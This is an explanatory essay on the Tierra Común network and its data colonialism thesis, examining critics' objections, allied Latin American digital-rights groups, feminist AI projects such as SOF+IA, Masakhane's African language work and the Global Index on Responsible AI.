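# Tierra Común and Its Allies: Data Colonialism, Digital Rights and AI Justice in the Global South

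## What Tierra Común is and what it argues

Tierra Común (Spanish for "common land" or "common earth") is a network of scholars and activists, most of them Latin American, that formed in 2020 to resist what its founders call data colonialism. They argue that the large-scale extraction of data from human life is a new stage of colonial appropriation, and they mean "colonial" literally. The network holds workshops and publishes its members' writing and recordings. It belongs to the wider AI justice movement, whose members judge artificial intelligence by its effects on inequality, labour, land and power. Many of them work in the Global South, the mostly formerly colonised countries outside the rich industrial world. AI safety is a separate field, whose researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

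### From a book talk to a network

The founders knew each other from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where they had formed a working group on emerging issues in digital society. Paola Ricaurte, a media scholar at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, named several of the group's members in the Institute of Network Cultures' 2026 interview *Digital Tribulations 15*. They included Nick Couldry, a media sociologist at the London School of Economics (LSE); Ulises Mejias, a Mexican communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego; and Sabelo Mhlambi, who has argued for bringing the African idea of ubuntu, or relational community, into AI governance.

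At the end of 2019, Ricaurte invited Couldry and Mejias to Mexico City to present their book *The Costs of Connection*. Couldry described the visit to Scott the following year in *Tierra Común interview*. The talk went well, and he suggested giving more of them around Latin America. Ricaurte replied that this would be difficult because none of her colleagues could afford to fly within the region. Couldry said he was shocked at how naive he had been. That evening they settled on a modest plan for a website to archive events on data colonialism wherever people held them. Europeans with travel money could fly in at their own expense, and nobody else would need to fly. They considered the name Tierras Nuevas ("new lands") but dropped it because it sounded a little too colonial.

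Work on the site began in late March 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home. Couldry used LSE resources to pay a developer. The site was in Spanish, English and Portuguese, and within months the network had about 30 people and had held its first event in Bogotá. Couldry insisted that nobody owned the idea and that it was not a Western one. He also acknowledged that a rich northern university had paid for the start, and that the network focused on Latin America partly because he had recently learned Spanish.

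Tierra Común brings people together and publishes the results, unlike an advocacy organisation with its own staff, campaigns and court cases. In February 2023 it co-organised a workshop in Mexico City on data justice, the fair treatment of people and communities through data (Derechos Digitales, 2023). In June 2024 researchers, activists and community organisations met under its name at Universidad Javeriana in Bogotá for sessions on topics including community wi-fi and Indigenous data governance. *A new fanzine from Tierra Común*, an account by one of the facilitators, describes how participants spent part of the day using scissors, glue and typewriters to make a 28-page magazine about data, bodies and territory. The organisers made 30 photocopies for the network's panel at that year's LASA conference. An audiobook on data colonialism appeared on the network's site in 2025.

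Couldry had hoped for a civic movement reaching well beyond universities. This record falls short of that, though not everyone in the room was an academic. Ricaurte gave no membership figure in 2026 to compare with Couldry's 30. She spoke of "a distributed governance model" and of members from civil society, academia and activism across the region, but she had just turned from Tierra Común to the feminist AI network she coordinates and could have been describing either.

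### The data colonialism thesis

Historical colonialism took land, the resources under it and the bodies to work it. In his introduction to the network's collective book, *Resisting Data Colonialism* by Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), Couldry argues that corporations, and sometimes governments, now take human social life in the form of data. A phone, a health app or a school's learning platform records what people do as they do it. Its operator can combine these records over time and across people, producing knowledge that companies can use to make money and governments can use to control people. Couldry grants that watching people for profit is old, and gives plantation owners' constant surveillance of enslaved workers as the extreme case. He thinks the scope, the fineness of detail and the way the records accumulate are new.

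Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, give a historical reason for calling data extraction colonialism rather than using "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for companies predicting and shaping behaviour for revenue. They start from historians such as Sven Beckert, who traced how slavery and seized land supplied industrial capitalism with raw materials and even with methods of controlling workers. The appropriation came first and made a new economy possible. If the extraction of data is an appropriation on the same scale, they argue, it may be preparing a new phase of capitalism in the same way. They call it a landgrab because, as under colonialism, a few people seize a resource outright, declare the world's resources theirs to use and present this as progress for all. Companies treat data as "just there", much as European powers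 treated inhabited territory as *terra nullius*, nobody's land, a parallel that Couldry and Mejias take from the legal scholar Julie Cohen.

Much of the argument depends on that "if". The history supports the claim that colonial seizure fed capitalism, but it cannot show that data extraction is a seizure of the same order, so on this point the thesis is partly a forecast. Couldry acknowledged this to Scott when he said that colonialism took fifty years to get going and that these are early days.

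The thesis is also broader than similar ones. The geographer Jim Thatcher and two colleagues used "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016. Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" refers to the power of US technology companies in the South, as a continuation of older empire. Couldry and Mejias argue that the new appropriation can happen wherever there are people, including in London, although they expect the worst consequences where it meets the legacy of historical colonialism. Their concept therefore covers both a comfortable European with a smartphone and a Guatemalan farmer, which many readers will find hard to accept. Mejias (2019), in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, made the point more carefully, saying that even privileged people can learn from those who have resisted colonialism for centuries.

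The thesis concerns extraction, whichever country does it, so Couldry and Mejias treat the United States and China as two poles of one extractive order. They contrast Silicon Valley's profit-driven model with a control-driven one under the Chinese Communist Party. Their political response was a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the Cold War states that sided with neither bloc. Most of their examples are American, however, and in 2021 they wrote that research on comparable Chinese efforts in Africa was still to be done. Kwet argues that US companies have much more global power than Chinese ones. Ricaurte's emphasis in 2026 was closer to Kwet's. She said that only two countries control their whole technological supply chain, but nearly all the pressure on Latin America that she described came from Washington and US companies. Couldry and Mejias have also applied the thesis to the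 American government at home, in *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025).

### Quijano's four domains

The underlying theory comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast formal colonial rule. He located these patterns in four domains: authority, economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. In the opening chapter of the 2023 book, Alejandro Mayoral Baños looks for coloniality in digital technology, one domain at a time.

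Mayoral likens the authority of colonial governments and armies to today's surveillance, biometric scanners and concentration of the world's data under US jurisdiction. A later chapter describes a 2021 proposal by the mayor of Recife, Brazil, to install 108 street clocks with facial-recognition cameras, under a 20-year contract that would give the winning company access to all the data.

The old economic pattern was to seize land and labour under legal cover. Today a few companies own the cables, servers and data, and Mayoral compares the intellectual-property rules that protect them with the doctrines that once legalised the taking of land. The book discusses labour elsewhere through Maria, a composite character who works for a Brazilian "click farm" and is paid as little as $0.0001 each time she likes or follows a social-media account.

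Mayoral's application is weakest on gender. Colonisers pushed women out of positions of power and treated them as a means of reproduction, and he argues that mostly white, male designers carry such hierarchies into software. But his main example is Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, which is about ethnicity. Better examples appear a few chapters later. In Argentina, Microsoft and the province of Salta monitored poor women and children with algorithms meant to prevent teenage pregnancy and school drop-out. Joana Varon, of the Brazilian group Coding Rights, adds that data categories continue the colonial erasure of Indigenous peoples' less binary understandings of gender.

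Finally, knowledge concerns whose way of understanding the world counts. Colonial powers enforced European ways of knowing over all others. Mayoral points to software written mainly in English and platforms where only people with a large following are heard. "Smart" farming is another example. Companies such as John Deere collect and control detailed data from the fields to support a way of farming that ignores what local farmers know.

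### The 2023 book and the Cerrillos campaign

Members wrote *Resisting Data Colonialism* over about a year of remote meetings, and it is free to download. The first part has five chapters of theory, followed by nine "stories of resistance", from Chiapas to a classroom in the American Midwest. At least two of the stories had already appeared on other organisations' blogs. The last part is a call to action, with an essay by Ricaurte, a lexicon and a list of ten ways to resist.

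The list's general recommendations include noticing how data systems work in one's own life, treating data as a common good, demanding reparations for harm, organising with the communities worst affected, supporting strong legislation and fighting for exploited data workers. The tenth entry is an invitation for readers to add their own. Ricaurte warns in her essay that new laws and technical adjustments will not be enough unless the economic relations behind the technology change.

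One practical example of resistance is the campaign against a data centre that Google proposed in 2019 in Cerrillos, a working-class commune of Santiago, Chile. Pamela Ramírez, one of the neighbours who fought it, recounts what happened. Residents worked through the technical filing themselves and found that Google's legal representative had bought rights to 228 litres of water per second. The cooling system would use 169 litres per second, and the area was in severe drought. The site would also hold more than 800,000 litres of diesel for backup generators. The mayor and the national government backed the project. In Chile companies can hold water rights in perpetuity, and officials told the neighbours nothing could be done.

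They made posters by hand in the style of the protests against Pinochet, with a skull as their emblem, and hung banners from highway footbridges. In October 2019 mass protests against inequality broke out across Chile and brought them young supporters. When the commune held a public consultation that December, the neighbours got the data centre onto the ballot. "No" won with close to 50 per cent, but the vote was not binding. They sold T-shirts and, once the pandemic came, face masks to pay a lawyer. After three years they dropped the case in exchange for safeguards for the diesel and a cooling system that would use less water.

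Some of Ramírez's figures are inconsistent. Her total of 7.19 billion litres a year matches the water rights of 228 litres per second, but the declared 169 litres per second would come to about 5.3 billion. She also writes that the centre would use twice as much water as the commune's 85,000 residents, at 15 cubic metres each, but does not give the period. If the figure is monthly, the residents use more than twice as much as the centre, and if it is yearly, the centre uses at least four times as much as the residents. Even five billion litres a year would be a heavy draw on a strained aquifer.

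The campaign won a change to the design, but the plan for the data centre survived. The residents campaigned about water, and Ramírez notes that they never raised the content of the data Google would store there. Cerrillos is therefore weaker evidence for the book's thesis than it first seems, because the residents opposed the extraction of water from the ground, an older practice, though here it would support the extraction of data.

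### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the thesis dilutes the violence of historical colonialism. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that platforms do not expand by brutal physical force, so their methods are not colonial and "data extractivism" is a more accurate name. Kate Crawford has raised a related worry that the comparison hides what colonialism was. Couldry and Mejias accept that platforms do not rely on such force, but reply that colonisers always used many methods and over time replaced much of the physical force with law, science and record-keeping. Couldry told Scott that the first colonisers needed either violence or lies because they shared no social relations with the people they met, but that two centuries of capitalism have since taught people to give things up without being forced.

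The two sides disagree about what defines colonialism. The thesis holds if the defining feature is the claim to other people's resources, but not if it is conquest, enslavement and mass death, however much data is taken. In reply, its proponents treat the absence of violence as merely confirming that dispossession has many means, but this makes it hard to think of an observation that would count against the thesis.

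Densua Mumford, a scholar of international relations at Leiden University, found the concept of data colonialism useful but asked whether it was decolonial. She argued that, for Quijano's school, colonialism was founded on a claim about knowledge. Europe treated its own standpoint as neutral and universal, and used this to justify destroying other ways of knowing and living. Couldry and Mejias mention this but build their concept on the extraction of resources. A liberal reader could therefore accept all of it and respond with privacy law, or a state could respond with national control of data, without challenging the European standpoint. Mumford wondered why Couldry and Mejias had not called it data *coloniality*.

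They published *Response on 'The decolonial turn in data and technology research'* (2021) in the same journal. The original article already contained a defence. It treats violence against ways of knowing as central to the continuity with earlier colonialism, and every struggle over data as also a struggle over what counts as rational. Mumford had quoted that passage as the closest they came to addressing her criticism. The network's book goes further by beginning from the four domains she said the concept left out, and Mayoral cites her there. Its remedies still include the kind of legislation she expected liberals to turn to.

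Other critics think the theory is too broad. Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, called Couldry and Mejias's idea of colonialism essentialist, with particular reference to China. Halpern, in *Uneven development*, accepts that colonial logics shape today's data systems but wants scholars to trace them through specific colonies and archives, because broad analogies between empires and platforms oversimplify the history. Couldry and Mejias had answered an earlier round of this criticism. They held that it would be a mistake to assume data extraction plays out identically everywhere, but that opposing a force companies really do try to apply everywhere requires naming it. They added that nobody should expect the new colonialism to mirror the old. This is a fair defence of having a general theory, but the archival work Halpern calls for still needs to be done.

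### The allied groups

- Latin American digital-rights groups defend human rights such as privacy and free expression where technology affects them. Derechos Digitales does so largely through law and policy, Coding Rights from a feminist position in Brazil, and Sursiendo alongside communities in Chiapas, Mexico.
- The Feminist AI Research Network (fAIr), in which Ricaurte has a coordinating role, funds and studies AI built on feminist principles.
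- African AI initiatives include work on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries by their commitments on AI and human rights.
- The DAIR Institute (Distributed AI Research Institute), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after leaving Google, does AI research independently of the large technology companies.

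## Latin American digital-rights groups: joint work, and individual or collective rights

Latin American digital-rights groups have organised at least two events with Tierra Común, and several people work in both circles. But Tierra Común's founders object to data extraction itself, whereas a digital-rights lawyer usually asks a court, a legislature or a company to respect a right that a particular person already has.

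### Derechos Digitales and Coding Rights

Derechos Digitales ("digital rights") started in Chile in 2005 and now has specialists from more than ten countries. It does research, lobbies on policy and intervenes in legal cases. Wahnish's *Anual Report* describes the organisation's work in 2025. When opponents of Ecuador's new intelligence law challenged it in the Constitutional Court, Derechos Digitales filed an amicus brief, an outside party's legal opinion, arguing that the law endangered privacy. It made submissions to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board reversed the removal of a poem critical of the Argentine government and, in a Peruvian case, ordered Meta to take down a religious group's post inciting violence against an activist. Staff also spoke in the Colombian and Chilean congresses about digital gender violence and deepfakes.

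The Brazilian group Coding Rights combines feminist research with campaigns and pays unusual attention to the futures that companies advertise. For a study of agribusiness, Joana Varon went to Agrishow, a yearly farm-technology fair in Ribeirão Preto, to see what kind of countryside the exhibitors were promoting. She and her colleague Mariana Tamari compared this vision with land conflicts in the Matopiba savannah. They argue that drones, AI and big data there have masked deforestation and violence, and help to push communities off the land. Tamari returns to this theme in *Between the algorithmisation of territories and the monoculture of data* (2026).

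### The Mexico City workshop

On 14 February 2023, 24 people from 12 countries met for a day, in Mexico City and online, to work towards a Latin American agenda on data. The 19 participating organisations included Derechos Digitales, Coding Rights, Sursiendo and Tierra Común.

Two versions of who organised it appear in Derechos Digitales' *Justicia de datos y bienes públicos digitales en América Latina*. In the main text, the organisers are Derechos Digitales, Tecnológico de Monterrey and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil-society groups. In a footnote, Tierra Común replaces the university, which is listed instead as a supporter, along with Tilburg University in the Netherlands and the feminist AI network fAIr. The discrepancy probably arose because Ricaurte has a role in the university, Tierra Común and fAIr's Latin American hub, so her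 work could have been credited to any of the three.

The day's many proposals included a manifesto that would treat data as a commons, a resource that a community holds and governs together. Participants also wanted to fight electronic-commerce treaties, which they said left governments unable to regulate data, and to explain all this in language that non-specialists could follow. One of their examples was Microsoft's carbon-offset agreements with Peruvian coffee growers. The growers deal with the company through digital platforms, and participants expected it to learn about the region's soils, plant cover and biodiversity in the process.

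### The Rio meeting and its proposals

The second joint event, which was larger, took place in Rio de Janeiro from 21 to 23 August 2024. Derechos Digitales, Tierra Común, fAIr, the surveillance-studies network LAVITS and the university laboratory MediaLab.UFRJ met researchers and activists there to discuss AI. UNESCO's head of AI ethics and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' rapporteur for free expression also took part. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes 2024) gives biographies of 28 participants, none of whom represented Coding Rights or Sursiendo, although Coding Rights had worked with LAVITS and MediaLab.UFRJ only that June on the meeting with Timnit Gebru described in its *AI for the common good*.

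After seven round tables, and working groups on subjects from data to public policy, the participants had a list of values they would not negotiate and a list of principles. Some of the principles are standard in human-rights law, such as privacy, legality and proportionality. Others go a good deal further:

- Economic development cannot justify using AI.
- People have a right to refuse it.
- Its use must stay within the limits of the planet.
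- Developers of AI for the common good should preferably not take money from Big Tech.

The Rio list of values also includes respect for the "autonomy and sovereignty of territories", which is a claim by communities. The principles are unranked, so if a village wanted to share data that one of its members wanted to keep private, both could cite the list.

The proposals included a Latin American fund for responsible AI, a regional AI observatory, more litigation through the inter-American human-rights system, investigations into who finances the dominant AI systems, and a World Tech Social Forum without the big technology companies. According to Mendes, the meeting ran out of time before anyone could settle the next steps. She suggested mapping the interests involved and agreeing on common priorities first, and thought COP30, the UN climate conference due in Brazil in 2025, might be a good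 moment for the forum.

There is little sign that the big proposals went ahead. Derechos Digitales' 2025 calendar has more than a hundred entries but doesn't include the forum or COP30, though another group may have held something similar. Derechos Digitales runs two grant funds, but it set up both before the Rio meeting, so neither is the fund proposed there.

Some smaller suggestions match what Derechos Digitales did later. Luciana Benotti, a computer scientist at the University of Córdoba in Argentina, had urged activists to attend developers' events such as KHIPU, a Latin American AI gathering where Derechos Digitales spoke in March 2025. Sofía Scasserra, an economist, had asked for alliances with unions, and in June 2025 Derechos Digitales campaigned for platform workers during the International Labour Conference. It also took part in a regional hearing on AI at the Inter-American Commission.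 Derechos Digitales might well have done all of this without the Rio meeting.

### TRAMAS and the Querétaro data centres

TRAMAS ("weaves") is a research and campaigning project about what digital infrastructure does to land and water. Coding Rights' *Launch of the TRAMAS platform* describes the coalition behind it as old friends who felt that the digital-rights field had not answered what the spread of connectivity does to the places that supply its minerals, water and land, or how it relates to climate collapse and inequality. The coalition consists of Coding Rights, Sursiendo, the Instituto Latinoamericano de Terraformación, Ricaurte and the activist Loreto Bravo, who guided the research. They published four case studies in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

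Ricaurte and Teresa Roldán Soria wrote the one on Querétaro, a small state in central Mexico that has become the country's main centre for data centres. They argue that policies adopted well before the data centres arrived favoured the industry's expansion and fixed Mexico in a subordinate place in the digital economy. Mexican governments had privatised state companies, deregulated finance and signed free-trade agreements. The state government presents the expansion as industrial progress and plays down its effects on people and territory, while state institutions disclose little. Environmental groups, Indigenous peoples and collectives defending water now face what Ricaurte and Roldán call a dispossession of the commons.

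"It's not drought, it's plunder" takes its title from a slogan. The slogan's causal claim is that people go short of water because of how it is shared out, not because of how much rain falls. This is plausible in a dry region that is trying to attract an industry that uses a lot of water. Proving it would require comparing the data centres' water use with that of farms, other factories and households, and allowing for rainfall. Residents of Cerrillos could at least attempt this comparison because they had Google's technical filing, which is why the complaint about official secrecy in Querétaro matters so much. The argument about trade policy is separate and would hold even if the data centres turned out to use a small share of the water.

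Sursiendo, the group from Chiapas, contributed a study by Jes Ciacci and Sofía Enciso of El Salto, a municipality near Guadalajara named after a waterfall on the Santiago River. A hydroelectric plant came first, then textile factories, and today 675 companies make up what promoters call the Mexican Silicon Valley. For twenty years a local collective, Un Salto de Vida, has fought the pollution and worked to restore the land. Much of the damage is older than the digital economy, so the case is better evidence of continuity with earlier industry than of anything peculiar to data.

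### Who connects the groups

Three people turn up repeatedly, though not always on behalf of the same organisation.

| Activity | Tierra Común | Ricaurte | Varon and Coding Rights | Ciacci and Sursiendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City workshop, 2023 | Organiser, according to the footnote | Her three institutions appear; the list gives no individual names | Coding Rights took part | Sursiendo took part |
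| *Resisting Data Colonialism*, 2023 | The network's own book | Co-author | The book uses an argument of Varon's | Ciacci is a co-author |
| Rio meeting, 2024 | Co-organiser | Represented Tierra Común and fAIr | Not among the biographies | Not among the biographies |
| TRAMAS | Appears only as Ricaurte's affiliation | Member; co-wrote the Querétaro case | Member; co-wrote the Brazilian case | Member; co-wrote the El Salto case |

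Ricaurte clearly acted for Tierra Común in Rio, where she also wrote the report's foreword with Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales and Fernanda Bruno of LAVITS. She seems to be an individual member of TRAMAS, because Coding Rights lists the other groups as organisations, with their people in brackets, but lists Ricaurte by name, with her two networks in brackets. TRAMAS is therefore stronger evidence of a close personal tie between Ricaurte and Coding Rights than of joint work between Tierra Común and Coding Rights.

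Varon's documented links are through her own organisation. Under its name, she contributed a piece on science fiction to a regional report on AI published by Derechos Digitales (2024). Ciacci's position is less clear. The 2023 book by Acevedo and colleagues is the work of "members and allies" of Tierra Común, without identifying which are which, and it lists Ciacci with Sursiendo. The overlap also includes less prominent people. Kruskaya Hidalgo Cordero, a union organiser, and Patricia Peña, of the University of Chile, both belong to Tierra Común but went to Rio for other institutions.

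Derechos Digitales lists about two dozen networks and alliances it belongs to, including fAIr and APC. Tierra Común is not on the list, so the link between the two groups appears to consist of particular events and people.

### Individual rights or a commons

Participants in the Mexico City workshop, which the digital-rights field had itself convened, felt that digital-rights organisations around the world tend towards individualism and defend only civil rights. They thought Latin America could do better because its movements have long claimed water, land and union rights in common. They added that Africa and Asia lack such a tradition, but Indian farmers and South African trade unionists have also claimed rights collectively.

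The coffee growers' case illustrates the critics' point. Data-protection law gives identifiable people rights over information about themselves. Information about soil and plant cover often identifies nobody, so the growers may have no privacy claim, even though a company that holds it for a whole region knows something valuable about all of them. DNA raises the problem in another way, because a sample that one person agrees to give also reveals things about relatives and ancestors whom nobody asked. In Querétaro the complaint is about water, which a data-protection authority could do nothing about.

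Participants also thought that individual rights could make it easier to trade data. If companies may buy and sell data as long as they follow the rules on personal information, each sale can be lawful while the community loses control. With a commons, the community would decide whether to allow use of the data, by whom, and on what terms. The workshop left open who belongs to the community, who speaks for it, and what happens to a member who disagrees.

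The state is a further difficulty. Participants described growing police surveillance in Brazil and a Colombian plan for a digital identity card that would let government bodies share data on the entire population. A government could easily present this data sharing as a public good. People would then need the individual right to privacy, so it is odd that the same document proposes dismantling "the privacy discourse".

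The argument for individual rights is mainly that someone can enforce them. A person has a claim, an institution has a duty, and a third body can rule on it. Derechos Digitales was able to ask Ecuador's Constitutional Court to strike down an intelligence law because the right to privacy already existed. Individual rights also benefit people other than the claimant, since a law struck down in one person's case no longer applies to anyone. Chile's net-neutrality law of 2010, the first in the world, stopped internet providers from arbitrarily blocking or slowing content for any of their customers.

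Enforcement can still be slow and partial. When the workshop met, Chile's reform of its data-protection law had been under discussion for more than eight years, and participants complained that many governments simply copied European laws. The Oversight Board, which gave Derechos Digitales two of its clearest successes in 2025, rules only on Meta's platforms.

A right can be both collective and enforceable, though. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights upheld the Awas Tingni community's collective ownership of its land against Nicaragua. Erick Huerta, who spoke in Rio, designed the legal strategy that gave Mexico's first Indigenous mobile-phone network access to the radio spectrum. The network needed lawyers and a regulator before it could operate. Courts know what it means for a community to own land or run a phone network, but they have much less guidance when a community claims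 its data.

*Latin America in a Glimpse* (Venturini, Lara and colleagues, 2025), Derechos Digitales' twentieth-anniversary report, helps show how well the workshop's criticism fits the organisation itself. The report describes a model of development that extracts both natural resources and information. Venturini finds colonial power relations in the layout of undersea internet cables, and cites the Querétaro study when she writes about communities resisting data centres. Her co-director, J. Carlos Lara, wants to dismantle colonial practices such as importing technology without consulting the people who will live with it. However, Venturini describes the business of data using Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism", which Couldry and Mejias chose not to use.

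Derechos Digitales has adopted much of the language of extraction without basing its work on the data colonialism thesis. It still works mainly as a rights organisation does, through briefs, hearings and submissions to the United Nations. But some of its demands are collective, such as labour standards for platform workers, and in December 2025 it joined a session on community-centred data governance. The criticism that such groups defend only individual civil rights is too strong for Derechos Digitales, at least by 2025, though it more fairly describes the legal tools available to them.

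### Money from the North

The groups have much the same problem with funding. Mendes reports that money for alternative technology comes mainly from philanthropy in the Global North, and that civil-society groups and universities end up competing for it. Some funding also comes from government aid. Canada's International Development Research Centre and its foreign ministry supported her report. TRAMAS relied on the Green Screen Coalition's Catalyst Fund, and the Brazilian office of Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation supported the Brazilian case.

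Derechos Digitales both receives grants and gives them. Its revenue in 2025 was about 1.03 billion Chilean pesos, a little over US$1 million. That year 77 applicants asked its Rapid Response Fund for help with digital emergencies, and 16 received it. Its Digital Rights Fund, which supports longer projects, received 118 applications and made nine grants. The average grant across the two funds was roughly $5,000. The grants reach groups too small to deal with a foreign foundation, but Derechos Digitales has to choose among organisations that are its allies in other settings.

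Corporate money is harder to refuse because other funding is so scarce. In Rio, participants described a steady flow of offers from Big Tech to developers and data activists, some of whom believe they can change the companies from inside. Participants suspected that the companies mostly wanted to improve their image. They asked for more varied sources of funding and for grants lasting 10, 15 or even 20 years. Short grants can pay for a three-day meeting and a good report on it, but a regional observatory or a case before the Inter-American Court needs staff who stay for years.

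## Feminist AI researchers, African initiatives and DAIR: whether to build, measure or refuse AI

When the Feminist AI Research Network (fAIr) asked Latin American teams for proposals in October 2025, it received 129 and had money for seven. Ricaurte told the Institute of Network Cultures that the proposals came from Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, young people on the outskirts of Brazilian cities and collectives of trans sex workers, among others. She wants to show that communities can build and govern AI themselves. Some of Tierra Común's allies focus instead on measuring what governments do about AI, and many allies, including Ricaurte, also defend a community's right to do without it.

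### Feminist prototypes

fAIr belongs to the A+ Alliance for Inclusive Algorithms, a coalition of technologists, activists and academics that formed in 2019. From 2021 to 2024 the Geneva organisation Women at the Table led it with the Costa Rica Institute of Technology. Universities in Monterrey, Bangkok and Cairo ran the regional hubs. The money came from Canada's International Development Research Centre, which lists a grant of two million Canadian dollars over 36 months in IDRC's *Advancing research on feminist artificial intelligence to advance gender equality and inclusion*.

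*Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI*, by the Costa Rican team that managed the grant (Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues), describes three stages of six months each. In the first, a team wrote a paper proposing a system to meet a community's need. If the idea was promising, the team then talked at length with the intended users and built a prototype, starting with paper mock-ups. The last stage was a pilot with partners such as universities and government bodies. A scientific committee chose the projects for two years, and then the network's coordinators did. Teams received half their money at the start and the rest once technical advisers had checked the work.

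Molina Cordero (2024) reports in *TEC colaboró en iniciativa global para el desarrollo de inteligencia artificial feminista* that the network received 51 applications from 17 countries between 2021 and 2023. She writes that it funded nine independent papers, of which four led to a prototype and five went on to a pilot. But she also mentions more than 15 projects, so the papers, prototypes and pilots may be 18 separate projects. Depending on the count, the success rate was either 18 or 35 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in the 2025 call.

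The grant was hard to administer. The budget was in Costa Rican colones, the funds arrived in Canadian dollars and most payments went out in US dollars, so staff had to redo the accounts several times. Costa Rican law required contracts in Spanish, which delayed teams elsewhere. The funder held back the final 15 per cent until it had approved the accounts, so the institute had to arrange a loan to cover the gap.

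One of the pilots was SOF+IA, a chatbot for Chilean women who face harassment and threats on social media. Fundación Datos Protegidos, a data-protection group, built it together with a gender statistics observatory. They began with focus groups of women from feminist organisations who had experienced such attacks. They used these to profile the likely user, a woman who is very active online and has some public voice, such as an activist, journalist or academic.

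A+ Alliance's *Prototype* sets out the original plan. A woman would report an attack by chatting with the bot, and the system would add her report to a database. It would learn to identify types of attack, typical keywords and the accounts involved, and would track how often attacks happened and whether they recurred. It could then raise an alert about a known aggressor or a coordinated campaign. It would also produce charts for the public, since Chile had no comprehensive statistics on the problem. The developers preferred open-source software. A+ Alliance's *SOF+IA* describes a pilot version supported by generative AI, which the team would test with at least three groups of users.

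Daniela Moyano, an information designer, assessed the chatbot against the principles of data feminism, which include challenging existing power structures and valuing many perspectives. She found that it put survivors' needs first but had limited resources and left some people out. A+ Alliance's *Evaluating Sof+IA in Light of Data Feminism Principles* credits her with developing the chatbot, so this is a self-assessment. A database of abuse reports and alleged aggressors is also very sensitive, a problem Tierra Común would recognise in a company's product. Whoever keeps the database needs rules on who may see it and how someone can contest an entry.

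Of all the groups discussed here, fAIr has the strongest tie to Tierra Común, and SOF+IA is one example of how closely the two networks overlap. Patricia Peña, a member of Tierra Común, directs Datos Protegidos and held a fAIr fellowship for a bot of this kind. Ricaurte and Kruskaya Hidalgo Cordero, members of both networks, presented fAIr's Latin American hub at a conference in October 2025, according to the programme from UERJ (2025), Rio de Janeiro's state university. The networks also co-organised the 2024 Rio meeting, and A+ Alliance's *Ecofeminismos y humanidades ambientales* (2023) reports that they were training student researchers together at Tecnológico de Monterrey.

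The A+ Alliance now also runs an African programme with the civic-technology group Code for Africa. According to A+ Alliance's *Gender & AI Innovation Collective*, the programme runs from February 2026 to June 2027, with funding from the Canadian centre and Britain's foreign ministry. Women's rights organisations bring a problem and their knowledge of the community, receive training and seed money, and keep what they build, which directly addresses the complaint about extraction. But the first phase, three months of work on a concept paper, is unfunded, according to A+ Alliance's *2025 Open Call to Women's Rights Organisations in Africa* (2025). The lack of funding favours groups that can spare the staff.

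### Masakhane and Google's money

Masakhane ("we build together" in isiZulu) is a network of researchers and volunteers who have been making language technology for African languages since 2019. Most of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages have little digital text for a model to learn from, so Masakhane has speakers produce the data, whether or not they have research training. To teach a model to recognise names, for example, speakers mark every person, place, organisation and date in news articles in their own language. Researchers then train a model on some of the articles and test it on the rest.

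In 2022 David Adelani and other Masakhane researchers published a collection of this kind, MasakhaNER 2.0, covering 20 languages. They also studied what to do for a language in which nobody has marked any text. The usual method is to train a model on English examples and hope that the skill carries over. Training on the most suitable other language instead raised the model's score by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed names and false ones. Similarities between languages may explain this without any theory of coloniality. Still, the result is measured evidence that English is a poor default for other languages, a claim the data colonialism literature usually makes without measurements.

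The volunteers relied partly on outside models and funding. Some of the models they adapted descend from one that Meta had released. The Lacuna Fund paid for the data. Its founders include Google's philanthropic arm, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Canadian centre that also funded fAIr. In July 2025 Google announced a further $3 million for Masakhane's African Languages Hub, to support work in more than 40 languages.

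This is hard to reconcile with the Rio principle on Big Tech money. A company that pays for language data can influence which languages and tasks come first, and it gains material for its own products. If the data are open, it can use them without paying. But other groups can use open data too, and annotating text in 40 languages is too much work for volunteers in their spare time. The Rio principle advises against taking such money but does not forbid it. For Masakhane, the practical test is whether speakers still decide what to work on and on what terms others may use the results.

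Masakhane and Tierra Común share the idea that people should make the technology that represents them. The guest biographies in Mendes's Rio report include nobody from Masakhane, so the report gives no evidence of direct contact between the two groups, though they may have had contact elsewhere.

### Scoring governments

Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, is best known for household surveys of who in Africa has a phone or an internet connection, how they use it and what keeps others offline. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) began there under Rachel Adams, who later founded the Global Center on AI Governance, where the index is now based. Fifteen organisations, mostly in the Global South, reviewed the index's method, and most of them also gathered evidence in their own countries or regions.

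The index divides responsible AI into 19 areas, such as gender equality, children's rights, labour protection, bias and redress for harm. In each area the researchers look for laws and policies, government action, and work by universities, companies and civil society. They turn the evidence into scores for human rights, governance and capacity. Nicolás Grossman, the index's director, and Gloria Guerrero, who heads the Latin American Open Data Initiative, write in the Rio report's prologue that the index's first edition covered 138 countries and jurisdictions. A summary of results later in the report gives 136, but 138 is the better figure and the one GIRAI itself publishes.

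| What the first edition looked for | Countries that had it |
|---|---|
| A national AI policy or strategy | 39% |
| Impact assessments for AI | 43 |
| A policy on gender equality in AI | 24 |
| A framework on AI and labour | 33, of which 7 have the force of law |

Most of the countries with a national strategy still scored low overall, so having a strategy is weak evidence that a country protects rights. International cooperation scored highest of the 19 areas, perhaps because signing a joint declaration is easier for a government than enforcing a labour rule. Brazil, Uruguay and Chile did best in Latin America, but civil society and universities in the region had been more active than governments on bias, gender, language and labour.

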